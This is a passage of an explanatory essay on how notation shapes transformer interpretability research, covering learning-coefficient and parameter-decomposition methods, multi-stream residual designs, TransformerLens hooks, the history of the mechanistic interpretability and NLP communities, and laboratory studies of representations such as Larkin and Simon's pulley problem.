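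$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect and the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. In both cases $m=1$ and the logarithm drops out. The rotations that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged also change its weights without changing its loss. The residual stream picture treats these rotations as a redundancy in the description, while singular learning theory includes them in its measure of how simple the model is.

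Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by making small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rises on average. Repeating this throughout training lets them study when a model acquired some structure as well as what the structure is. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used $\lambda$ to divide the training of small transformers into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapted it to individual attention heads. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that this version separates heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, and that researchers have applied related methods to models with 9 billion parameters.

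A single number for a whole network can't show which part changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that finding when performance suddenly jumped during training doesn't identify the components responsible, because every component may have changed smoothly.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features. Parameter decomposition splits its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed writing all of a model's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components, $\theta=\sum_c P_c$, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the entire model, which made the method very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately into simple pieces:

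$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A piece reads how far the input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(1,1)+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(1,-1)$$

If the input is (2, 2), the second piece reads 0, and deleting it would not change the output, (4, 0). If the input is (1, −1), the first piece can be deleted instead. All four numbers in the matrix are nonzero, so looking at individual weights would not reveal this division.

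In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Removing any combination of truly idle pieces should do no harm, so during training they searched for the most damaging ways to remove supposedly idle pieces and adjusted the decomposition to withstand them.

Using this approach, Bushnaq and colleagues found that pieces of the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A model's mechanisms may therefore cross the boundaries between heads, although the 2021 framework makes the head look like the natural unit by writing a layer as a sum over heads. One piece of the query weights, for instance, responded to certain forms of verbs like "to be", and together with a piece of the key weights it detected "it" followed by such a verb. The researchers also edited the weights by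 hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which is decent evidence that they understood that part of the model.

### Models without a plain running sum

Everything so far describes the same kind of network in different ways. Since late 2025, companies have also changed the network. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep several streams side by side, usually four:

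$$x\leftarrow x+F(x)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad X\leftarrow H_{\text{res}}X+H_{\text{post}}^\top F(H_{\text{pre}}X)$$

$F$ is what a layer computes, and each row of $X$ is one stream. $H_{\text{pre}}$ sets how much the layer reads from each stream, $H_{\text{post}}$ how much it writes to each, and $H_{\text{res}}$ how the streams mix. All three can vary with the text. Suppose two streams each hold a single number, 4 and 2. The layer might read their average, 3, and return 1, which goes entirely to the first stream. If the mixing step keeps 75% of each stream and takes 25% from the other, it turns 4 and 2 into 3.5 and 2.5. Adding the layer's output then gives 4.5 and 2.5.

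Mixing can make training unstable. A mixing step that enlarged the streams by 10% at each of 86 sublayers would enlarge them about 3,600-fold. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) prevents this with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, in which no mixing weight is negative and every row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sums to one.

Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, changed the sum itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that adding up every layer's output with equal weight makes the total grow with depth and dilutes what each layer contributes. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* sets the old and new inputs to layer $l$ side by side, with $v_0$ for the token embedding and $v_i$ for the output of each earlier sublayer:

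$$h_l=\sum_{i<l}v_i\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad h_l=\sum_{i<l}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i$$

The weights $\alpha_{i\to l}$ sum to one and depend on the token, so each layer gets its own mixture of earlier outputs, and no single vector runs through the whole network. The idea that a model must clear old information out of a crowded stream is also much less convincing here, because a later layer can give that information a low weight. A more efficient version uses ordinary addition within blocks of layers and the learned weights only between blocks.

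*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a third design, the Gated Residual. It has four streams that never mix, and each layer reads them through a gate that scales every coordinate separately.

| Design | One shared stream? | Is a layer's input still a sum of earlier outputs? | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Yes | Yes, all weighted equally | Fixed |
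| Hyper-connections | No, usually four | Yes, with weights that depend on the text | A fixed matrix times a number that varies |
| Attention residuals | No, a new mixture for each layer | Yes, with weights that depend on the text | A fixed matrix times a number that varies |
| Gated Residual | No, four | Yes, with a varying weight for every coordinate | Vary coordinate by coordinate |

As in the plain case, the table ignores normalization. Contributions still add in every row, but not every row keeps a single stream and fixed virtual weights. In the earlier two-head example, a neuron had a virtual weight of 1 from the second head and received −1. With hyper-connections or attention residuals, it might receive −0.3 on one text and −0.9 on another. A researcher can still freeze these numbers, as Elhage and colleagues froze the attention weights, but this has the same drawback.

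The rotation argument also fails for the Gated Residual. Its gate treats each coordinate separately and depends on the text, so it can't be merged into the neighbouring weights. Rotating the streams would change what the gate does, so this design has a privileged basis regardless of the optimizer.

Several released models now use these designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections. According to its launch announcement, Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has attention residuals as one of its two main architectural changes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the Gated Residual, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the block version of attention residuals. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and a simpler form of hyper-connections.

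### Applying interpretability methods to the new designs

About three months after DeepSeek's paper, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) adapted interpretability methods to models with several streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, they noted that most techniques assume a single stream, and they released their own 781-million-parameter model with four. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For one pair, restoring either stream repaired 75% to 81% of the damage, so the two could largely replace each other. For another pair, the figures were 82% and 67%. The model recalled only 65 of the 21,919 facts they checked, so they measured changes in its predictions instead of its accuracy.

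In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) adapted a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for all four streams. In their small models, most of the features ended up in one stream, which also accounted for most of the reading and writing, so the models had in effect gone back to something close to a single stream.

Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. A typical sublayer used about two of the four streams, but the main stream changed with depth. Turning off the mixing raised perplexity by 41% in the first half of the network and by 1.9% in the second half. When they instead replaced each mixing step in the first half with its average over many texts, perplexity rose by 0.2%. So the mixing hardly needs to vary with the text in this model, and that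 part of the virtual weights is close to fixed.

Attention residuals let researchers read off how much each layer draws on earlier ones, which they have to infer in a plain transformer. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights show what matters, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The MLP layers gave 60% of their weight to the current block and 23% to the token embedding, but cutting off the embedding did about five times as much damage as cutting off the block. Javadov also loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software, which displayed weights averaging 84% on the current block. The loading formula produced these weights, so they reflected the formalism and not anything the model had learned.

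In the closest comparison between architectures, the Qwen Team trained a 20-layer model with the Gated Residual and an otherwise identical one without it, then calculated what share of each layer's input came from each earlier layer. The first attention-type layer contributed 2% of layer 15's attention input without the Gated Residual and 14% with it. In all five Gated Residual models they examined, one stream specialized in carrying information over long distances and the other three stayed mostly local. These measurements require each layer's input to be an exact sum of earlier contributions, which it still is in the new design.

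New designs also bring new metaphors. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes hyper-connections as a memory in which layers store their outputs under keys and later layers look them up. This metaphor suggests asking what a layer looks up, which few people would ask about a channel that carries every layer's output to all later layers.

### Why the alternatives are rarer

The residual stream picture may dominate because it crowds out alternatives, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Peng and colleagues' remark about single-stream methods suggests that researchers had built the assumption of a single stream into their techniques. Some software has the same limitation. *vLLM-Lens*, which is fast enough for trillion-parameter models, currently works only with the residual stream, so anyone studying something else in a very large model has to extend it or use another tool.

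The other explanation is that researchers have so far learned less about large models from the rival approaches. The clustering theorem leaves out MLP layers, the C-RASP theorem establishes what a class of transformers can do without describing any trained model, and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model less than a thousandth the size of commercial ones. Researchers have already applied the directions-in-the-stream approach to Anthropic's Claude models, so someone who wants to know why a large model gave a particular answer has good reason to start there.

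The second explanation seems stronger for RASP and the particle view, because their theorems are about transformers in general. It is harder to judge for singular learning theory and parameter decomposition, which do aim to explain trained networks. A method that fewer people work on will also produce fewer results, so a short record fits both explanations. But neither method seems to be excluded. Bushnaq and colleagues still describe attention in terms of QK and OV circuits, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) connects parts of the weights to features in the activations. Borrowing this shared vocabulary may help the newer methods find readers, but it could also steer their research towards questions that the old notation handles well.

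Researchers adapted their methods quickly, which is evidence against a strong version of crowding out. By August 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) had announced a tool that handles models with several streams and runs the Jacobian lens, the method behind the workspace study, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, most of this work extends the old picture by treating the new models as having several residual streams, so it gives little evidence about how easily people could adopt a completely different one.

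The researchers in these comparisons were not randomly assigned to formalisms. Mathematicians who already knew differential equations chose the particle view, and they might have proved interesting theorems in any notation. Comparing their results with those of Elhage and colleagues can show that someone answered a question within a formalism, but not how many people would have asked that question if they had first learned a different formalism.

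The change in architecture is somewhat better evidence, because DeepSeek and Moonshot made it to train better models, not to suit interpretability researchers. Still, the new models differ from older ones in many other ways, and researchers chose which of them to study. Matched pairs remove those other differences. Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models on the same amount of data, one with ordinary residual connections and one with attention residuals, and the Qwen Team's 20-layer pair takes even less compute to study. Randomly assigning teams to the models in a pair would show whether people find different things when the running sum is missing, but nobody seems to have tried this.

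## Courses, software and the division between research communities

Most people learn a notation from a course, a tutorial or software before they have any reason to compare it with another. But in October 2024, David Bau's interpretability class at Northeastern University compared the Anthropic framework with a primer by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, which aims to give the interpretability literature a common notation.

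### A class that compared two notations

Loftus and colleagues planned the session as a break from learning new methods. They wanted to specify what objects the class was working with, and asked whether doing so would suggest new research. They also said that nobody had really standardized the field's notation.

The two texts disagree about which side of a vector a matrix goes on. The framework writes vectors as columns and puts the matrix on the left, while the primer writes them as rows and puts the matrix on the right. Anyone who copies a matrix from one text to the other without flipping it gets a different answer:

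$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Names can also stop matching the notation when the vector convention changes. In the framework, which uses column vectors, a head copies $W_O W_V x$, so "OV" lists the matrices in written order. With row vectors, the same product is $x W_V W_O$, and the name is backwards. The class notes use row vectors for the primer and column vectors for the framework, so students had to keep track of both.

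The framework also uses tensor products, which Loftus and colleagues had to define for the class. It writes a head as $A\otimes W_{OV}$, where $A$ is the table of attention weights between positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Two heads in a row then combine by a simple rule:

$$(A_2\otimes W_2)(A_1\otimes W_1)=(A_2A_1)\otimes(W_2W_1)$$

The right-hand side has the form of a single head, which gives rise to the idea of a virtual attention head. Suppose the later head puts 0.5 of its attention on position 3, and the earlier head at position 3 put 0.8 of its attention on position 1. Through position 3, the combined head then puts 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of its attention on position 1. The primer writes attention as a sum over positions, so the same result takes two nested sums, but its readers can follow the calculation for one token without learning a new operation.

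The third reading, by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and colleagues, rewrites a model's weights in terms of its vocabulary by multiplying them by the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues used this to compare two models of BERT, an early transformer, that were trained separately with the same data and objective. When they matched the MLP layers of the two models using the original weights, the matches looked random. After the rewriting, layers in one model matched layers in the other. One would expect this if each model had its own arbitrary axes, because the vocabulary gives both models a common set of coordinates in which to compare them.

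Loftus and colleagues ended with discussion questions, including whether the framework's intuitive style or the primer's concrete one was better to read, but the notes don't record an answer. The next chapter of the course, also from Bau Lab, begins with the division of heads into QK and OV circuits and uses it to introduce induction heads, so students needed at least that part of the framework whichever style they preferred.

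The conventions still hadn't settled two years later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists its symbols in an appendix and states that all its vectors are columns, but the most popular software uses rows.

### Guides and training programmes

People who don't take a university course can learn from free guides, several of them by Neel Nanda. One of these, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field's terms and suggests looking up missing ones on the web or the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A guide to prerequisites by Nanda and Smith puts linear algebra first in its list of mathematics. This is sensible advice for almost any work on neural networks, and it prepares readers particularly well for the framework.

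ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Participants spent one week on transformers and interpretability. They practised with the TransformerLens software library and studied induction heads, the indirect object identification circuit, superposition, sparse autoencoders, and newer topics such as attribution graphs.

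ARENA participants' confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and their confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2. These are self-ratings with no comparison group, and five days of supervised practice would probably raise confidence whatever notation the course used. Participants estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One thought the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than much faster learning.

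The course also introduces people to each other. ARENA selects applicants partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety, and it advertises mainly through AI safety channels. Participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. The speakers included researchers from Google DeepMind, and Matthew Wearden of MATS gave a careers talk. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. ARENA listed MATS scholars first among its alumni destinations when it advertised the previous round.

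A person can go from Nanda's glossary to ARENA, then to MATS and a job, using much the same vocabulary and meeting many of the same people throughout. If they go on to work on the same problems as their teachers, the notation is only one possible reason.

ARENA's materials also reach people who never attend. In *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, a talk from Aalto University in Finland, Poncini (2024) named three inspirations: the framework, ARENA's tutorial, and Jordan Taylor's introduction to a graphical tensor notation, which draws matrices and their products as diagrams. So at least some newcomers hear about an alternative notation early.

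### What the software makes easy

TransformerLens, which Nanda created, lets researchers read or change a model's activations while it runs. According to its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, ordinary software makes a model's weights fairly easy to access but its activations much harder. The library therefore attaches named access points, or "hooks", to every activation its developers considered notable. Many of the original names refer to places in the residual stream: `resid_pre` is the stream before a block of layers, `resid_mid` is between attention and the MLP layer, and `resid_post` is after the block.

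As an exercise, suppose a student wants to know how GPT-2 completes "The Colosseum is in". Once the model has loaded, these lines run it, look up the stream after block 5, and calculate the OV matrix of head 3 in that block:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in")
stream = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]
ov = model.blocks[5].attn.W_V[3] @ model.blocks[5].attn.W_O[3]
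```

Each measurement takes a single line. (The last line multiplies V by O, in that order, because the library uses row vectors.) Removing the head takes slightly more, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains. The student writes a short function that sets the head's output to zero and attaches it to the right hook:

```python
def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
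    "The Colosseum is in",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
```

Other measurements are harder. To remove only what this head contributes to one later head, the student has to save its output and subtract it from the later head's input, without changing the input to any other part of the model. To find out whether the model arranges the months in a circle, the student needs a set of prompts, a way to choose the right plane, and a test of whether the model uses it. No hook corresponds to a circle or to a mechanism spread over several heads, like those Bushnaq and colleagues found.

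The easy measurements mostly concern places the framework names, and the hard ones concern relationships between places or the shape of what the model stores there. This could steer students towards asking where something happens. But any software would make reading a value easier than testing a hypothesis, so the difference in effort isn't all due to the notation.

TransformerLens also encourages the habit of studying a model through its activations. The library's main tutorial presents looking at all of a model's internal activations as the first basic operation in mechanistic interpretability, and shows how to do it with one command. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, got many of their results by multiplying weights together. A student who learned the field from the software might use the framework's terms every day but rarely use its algebra.

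Until recently, TransformerLens also rewrote each model as it loaded. It merged LayerNorm's scales and constants into neighbouring weights and subtracted averages from the unembedding matrix and from the weights that write to the residual stream. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the numbers a researcher sees inside the model. For example, subtracting the average might turn the logits 5, 3 and 1 into 2, 0 and −2, which softmax converts into the same probabilities. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the logit lens gives wrong attributions on the original weights, so some measurements that look like simple readings depend on the rewriting.

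In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced that the library would now load the original weights unless users ask for the rewritten ones. The old version had its own implementation of the transformer, and support for new models fell behind because contributors had to fit each one into it. This was the main reason for the new version, which wraps existing implementations instead and supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0.

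The new version also replaces the residual stream names with more uniform ones. For example, `hook_resid_pre` becomes `hook_in` and `hook_resid_post` becomes `hook_out`. The old names still work as aliases, though Larson says version 4.0 might remove them. Other tools have also adopted the old names. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find, labels one set of GPT-2 features `blocks.3.hook_resid_pre`.

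The change seems to have made one mistake easier. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's output. These are different vectors. If an entry in the stream is 4 and attention adds −1, that entry is 3 in the first vector and −1 in the second. The old names, `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`, distinguished them. This is probably a documentation error, but it would have been much harder to make when the name for the stream included `resid`.

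Some models don't fit the old names. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, so the library can't offer the usual separate access points for each. In models that apply normalization after a layer instead of before it, some of the old names refer to a different point in the calculation.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Newcomers and experienced researchers both ask what makes some interpretability research "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe took up this question and found four meanings of the word in use. The narrow technical meaning is research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, usually by intervening on it. The broad technical meaning is any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning is research by members of a particular community, and the broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research.

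A few invented examples illustrate how far apart these are. ACL here means the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for natural language processing (NLP).

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL paper that changes activations to explain a grammatical choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ACL paper that predicts parts of speech from activations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
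| Alignment Forum post that lists the texts that activate a neuron | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACL paper that only compares a model's outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

The Alignment Forum post is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense and the first ACL paper is not, even though the paper does more to identify a causal mechanism. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they explain only part of how a model continues a repeated pattern.

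Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the 2020 circuits essays. He was working on image recognition, where the dominant method was saliency, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Olah later confirmed that he wanted a name to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency. At the time, NLP had much less influence on machine learning than computer vision did. Saphra counted citations at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning and found that more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

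The name "mechanistic interpretability" was useful in computer vision, where it distinguished the work from saliency methods. It was less useful in NLP, where researchers were already studying neurons, attention heads and internal representations, sometimes with causal experiments. The contrast with saliency has also faded, because researchers who call their work mechanistic now use related gradient-based methods.

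### How two communities came to study the same models

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what language models learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that much of this work would look familiar to the newer community. NLP researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from activations, and argued about whether the model used that information. Critics of sparse autoencoders later raised the same issue. NLP researchers had also been interested in sparse representations for years.

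The newer community formed after Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and switched from images to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI progress. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and its members may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

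New members often didn't hear about the older work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the language model reading lists in popular tutorials and guides started with work from 2021 or 2022. The framework dates from December 2021, so these lists covered almost everything written in its terms but left out most of what NLP researchers had published about the same questions.

When the newer community started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others joked about the time of year when people reinvent probing.

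The division is especially clear in how activation patching has been credited. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on ROME, a model-editing method. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig and colleagues, and separately Atticus Geiger and colleagues, had first applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not the ROME paper, even though the paper used it. It would be hard to draw that line by method alone, and Nanda wrote that the field was distinct in its culture and "research taste".

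The newer community contributed new ideas. Earlier NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, and work on induction heads extended this to how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the community with making interpretability popular. Many NLP researchers then began calling their own work mechanistic, partly to join the conversation and partly because students and funders were looking for it.

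Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by background and social network, so their finding that social ties separate the two communities is unsurprising. Their comparison of methods isn't circular in this way and is better evidence that the two groups were doing similar work.

### Evidence from citations and surveys

Citations could show more directly whether the communities read each other. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers published at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023. Among papers from those conferences, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, only 37.1% of them from other interpretability papers.

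So NLP researchers in other areas do cite interpretability work. But this is weak evidence about the division that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, because Mosbach and colleagues built their starting set from NLP conference papers. They acknowledge that the study could miss influential work on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum, in Anthropic's posts and at general machine learning conferences, where most of the newer community published. A low figure for citations within the NLP conference track doesn't show how often that track cited Anthropic, or how often Anthropic cited it.

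Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, mostly academics in NLP. Of the respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Mosbach and colleagues noticed that influential papers often introduce new metaphors, such as MLP layers as key-value memories, or components that read from and write to the residual stream. They suggested that these metaphors may help explain the papers' influence. This is plausible, but they didn't compare influential papers with similar ones that lacked a metaphor.

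The survey is more useful for showing how far the vocabulary had spread. When Mosbach and colleagues asked how often people used concepts from interpretability, their examples included induction heads and key-value memories. By 2024, then, NLP researchers were presenting induction heads, an idea from the Anthropic framework, to their colleagues as an ordinary example of interpretability research. A quarter of those who said what the field lacked mentioned a unified understanding, so they evidently still lacked one despite the shared vocabulary.

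### Whether the division has narrowed

Saphra and Wiegreffe already saw signs of unity in 2024. Long-standing NLP researchers spoke at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and members of the newer community were submitting more papers to machine learning conferences. The newer community still rarely submitted to specialist NLP venues, even after Belinkov publicly invited them. ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review had been one deterrent, but ACL has since dropped them.

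Several later papers brought the groups together. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, as well as academics such as Bau, Geva and Geiger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Saphra, Geva, Yoshua Bengio and others, says that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". It traces the field's history back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and earlier, which gives newcomers a much longer history than a reading list from 2021 would. It also cites blog posts alongside formal publications, distinguishes them by colour, and cautions readers not to assume that unreviewed work is worse.

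Other accounts are less positive. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) retells the dispute over rediscovered methods and says that academics haven't broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". This seems to conflict with Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that NLP researchers increasingly embrace it, though the two papers may be describing different academics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that people still closely associate mechanistic interpretability with Anthropic, AI safety and Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, although academic labs increasingly work on it. It also describes a newer split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific theory of how models work, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Both camps grew out of mechanistic interpretability and inherited its vocabulary,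 so a shared vocabulary doesn't prevent a field from dividing.

The gap between the communities has probably narrowed, at least among senior researchers. The evidence is mostly author lists and the impressions of people involved. Researchers who write a survey together are more likely than most to read each other's work, and neither kind of evidence measures how often a typical paper from one community now cites the other.

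### Vocabulary as a cause or a marker

Activation patching is probably the best evidence that vocabulary is a cause of the division between research communities. Vig and colleagues presented the method as causal mediation analysis, Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention, and Meng and colleagues called it "causal tracing". Someone who searched for "activation patching" could easily miss all three. Likewise, an NLP researcher might not recognize a familiar question behind the phrase "reading from the residual stream".

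But the newer community would probably have missed much of the older work even if everyone had used the same words. Its members read forums that NLP researchers didn't use, and their reading lists started after most of that work had appeared. Belinkov criticized a paper for not engaging with earlier research, not for its terminology. Probing kept its name when it moved between the communities, and people still accused the newer one of reinventing it.

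The vocabulary also spread to researchers outside the community that introduced it. Dar and Geva, who worked in NLP, extended the framework's approach to the rest of the transformer, Ferrando and colleagues helped explain its terms, and Bau taught them at a university. By 2024 both communities could discuss the residual stream, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the two groups still preferred different venues and came from different backgrounds. This is fairly good evidence that people, funding and publishing habits had created the boundary and that vocabulary mostly marked it. Vocabulary may still have helped maintain the boundary, for example if reviewers or employers took familiar terms as a sign that someone belonged.

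Observing the field can't separate these influences much further, because they all changed together. The newer community started going to academic conferences in 2023, around the time NLP researchers were adopting its terms and money was coming into the field. Any of these could have brought the groups closer. These courses can't isolate the effect of notation on individual researchers either. Everyone at ARENA studies the same curriculum, and everyone in Bau's class saw both notations, so neither course has a comparison group.

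## Laboratory studies of how notation affects reasoning

Psychologists can give people the same problem in two forms and compare how well they do on each, a comparison that the interpretability courses lack. This works only if both forms really pose the same problem.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, defined two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in each one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything that is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. For example, the stacked version of an attention layer and the sum over heads are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Larkin and Simon point out that what counts as easy depends on the methods available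 to the reader or computer.

### A pulley problem in words and in a diagram

Their first example is a physics problem. A weight of 1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B is fixed to the ceiling, and the second weight also hangs from pulley C. The task is to find how heavy the second weight is, assuming that nothing moves and that the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing.

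Tension is the same all along a rope, so the first rope has a tension of 1. It pulls down on both sides of pulley A, which gives the second rope a tension of 2. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, so pulley C can support 4. Pulley C supports 4 of the second weight and the first rope supports 1, so the second weight is 5.

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of short statements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p", and worked out how a simple program would solve it. The program reads through the list in order, starting from the place where it last found something useful. It needs only seven inferences but has to look at list items 138 times. The first inference alone takes 25 looks, because the program has to check that no other rope holds up the first weight.

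They then gave each item a location, as in a diagram, and let the program read everything at a location at once and move to neighbouring locations. The program made the same seven inferences with almost no searching, because each rope is next to the things it holds up.

The figure of 138 comes from a model of a problem solver, not from timing people, and a more efficient search of the list would reduce it. Larkin and Simon also mention that everyone they watched tackle the problem started by drawing a sketch, so people who know a better representation than the one they were given can switch to it.

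In their second example, two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and also cross each other. The task is to prove that two triangles have the same size and shape, but the description of the figure mentions only lines. Anyone who draws the lines sees the triangles immediately, while a program working from the description has to construct them first. A transformer's virtual weights are implicit in much the same way.

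Diagrams don't always help. Larkin and Simon note that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but these may not be the ones needed to solve the problem. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon's explanation is that a diagram is largely useless to students who haven't learned any rules for making inferences from it.

### Multiplying with Arabic and Roman numerals

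The same point applies to Arabic numerals, the most familiar example of a good notation. To multiply 27 by 14, one calculates 27 × 4 = 108 and 27 × 10 = 270, then adds the results to get 378.

In Roman numerals the problem is XXVII times XIIII (writing 14 without subtraction makes it easier). Multiplying by X means replacing each symbol with one worth ten times as much, which gives CCLXX. Multiplying by IIII means writing XXVII four times. Putting everything together gives

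$$\text{CC}\;\;\text{L}\;\;\text{XXXXXXXXXX}\;\;\text{VVVV}\;\;\text{IIIIIIII}$$

Five of the I's make a fifth V, four of the V's make two more X's, and ten of the twelve X's make a C. The answer is CCCLXXVIII, or 378.

Multiplying with Roman numerals takes much more writing than with Arabic numerals, but it needs no multiplication table. The Arabic method is short only for someone who already knows that 4 × 7 is 28 and how to carry the 2. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) mention that everybody knows Arabic numerals are better for multiplication, but they don't test this. A fair test would be hard to design because nearly everyone has had years of practice with Arabic numerals and almost none with Roman numerals. Comparing experienced users of the residual stream notation with beginners in a rival notation would have the same problem.

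### Rules that people can see and rules they must remember

Zhang and Norman largely avoided this problem by using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move three objects of different sizes between three places. Under their version's rules, players could move only one object at a time, put an object only where it would be the largest, and pick up only the largest object in any place.

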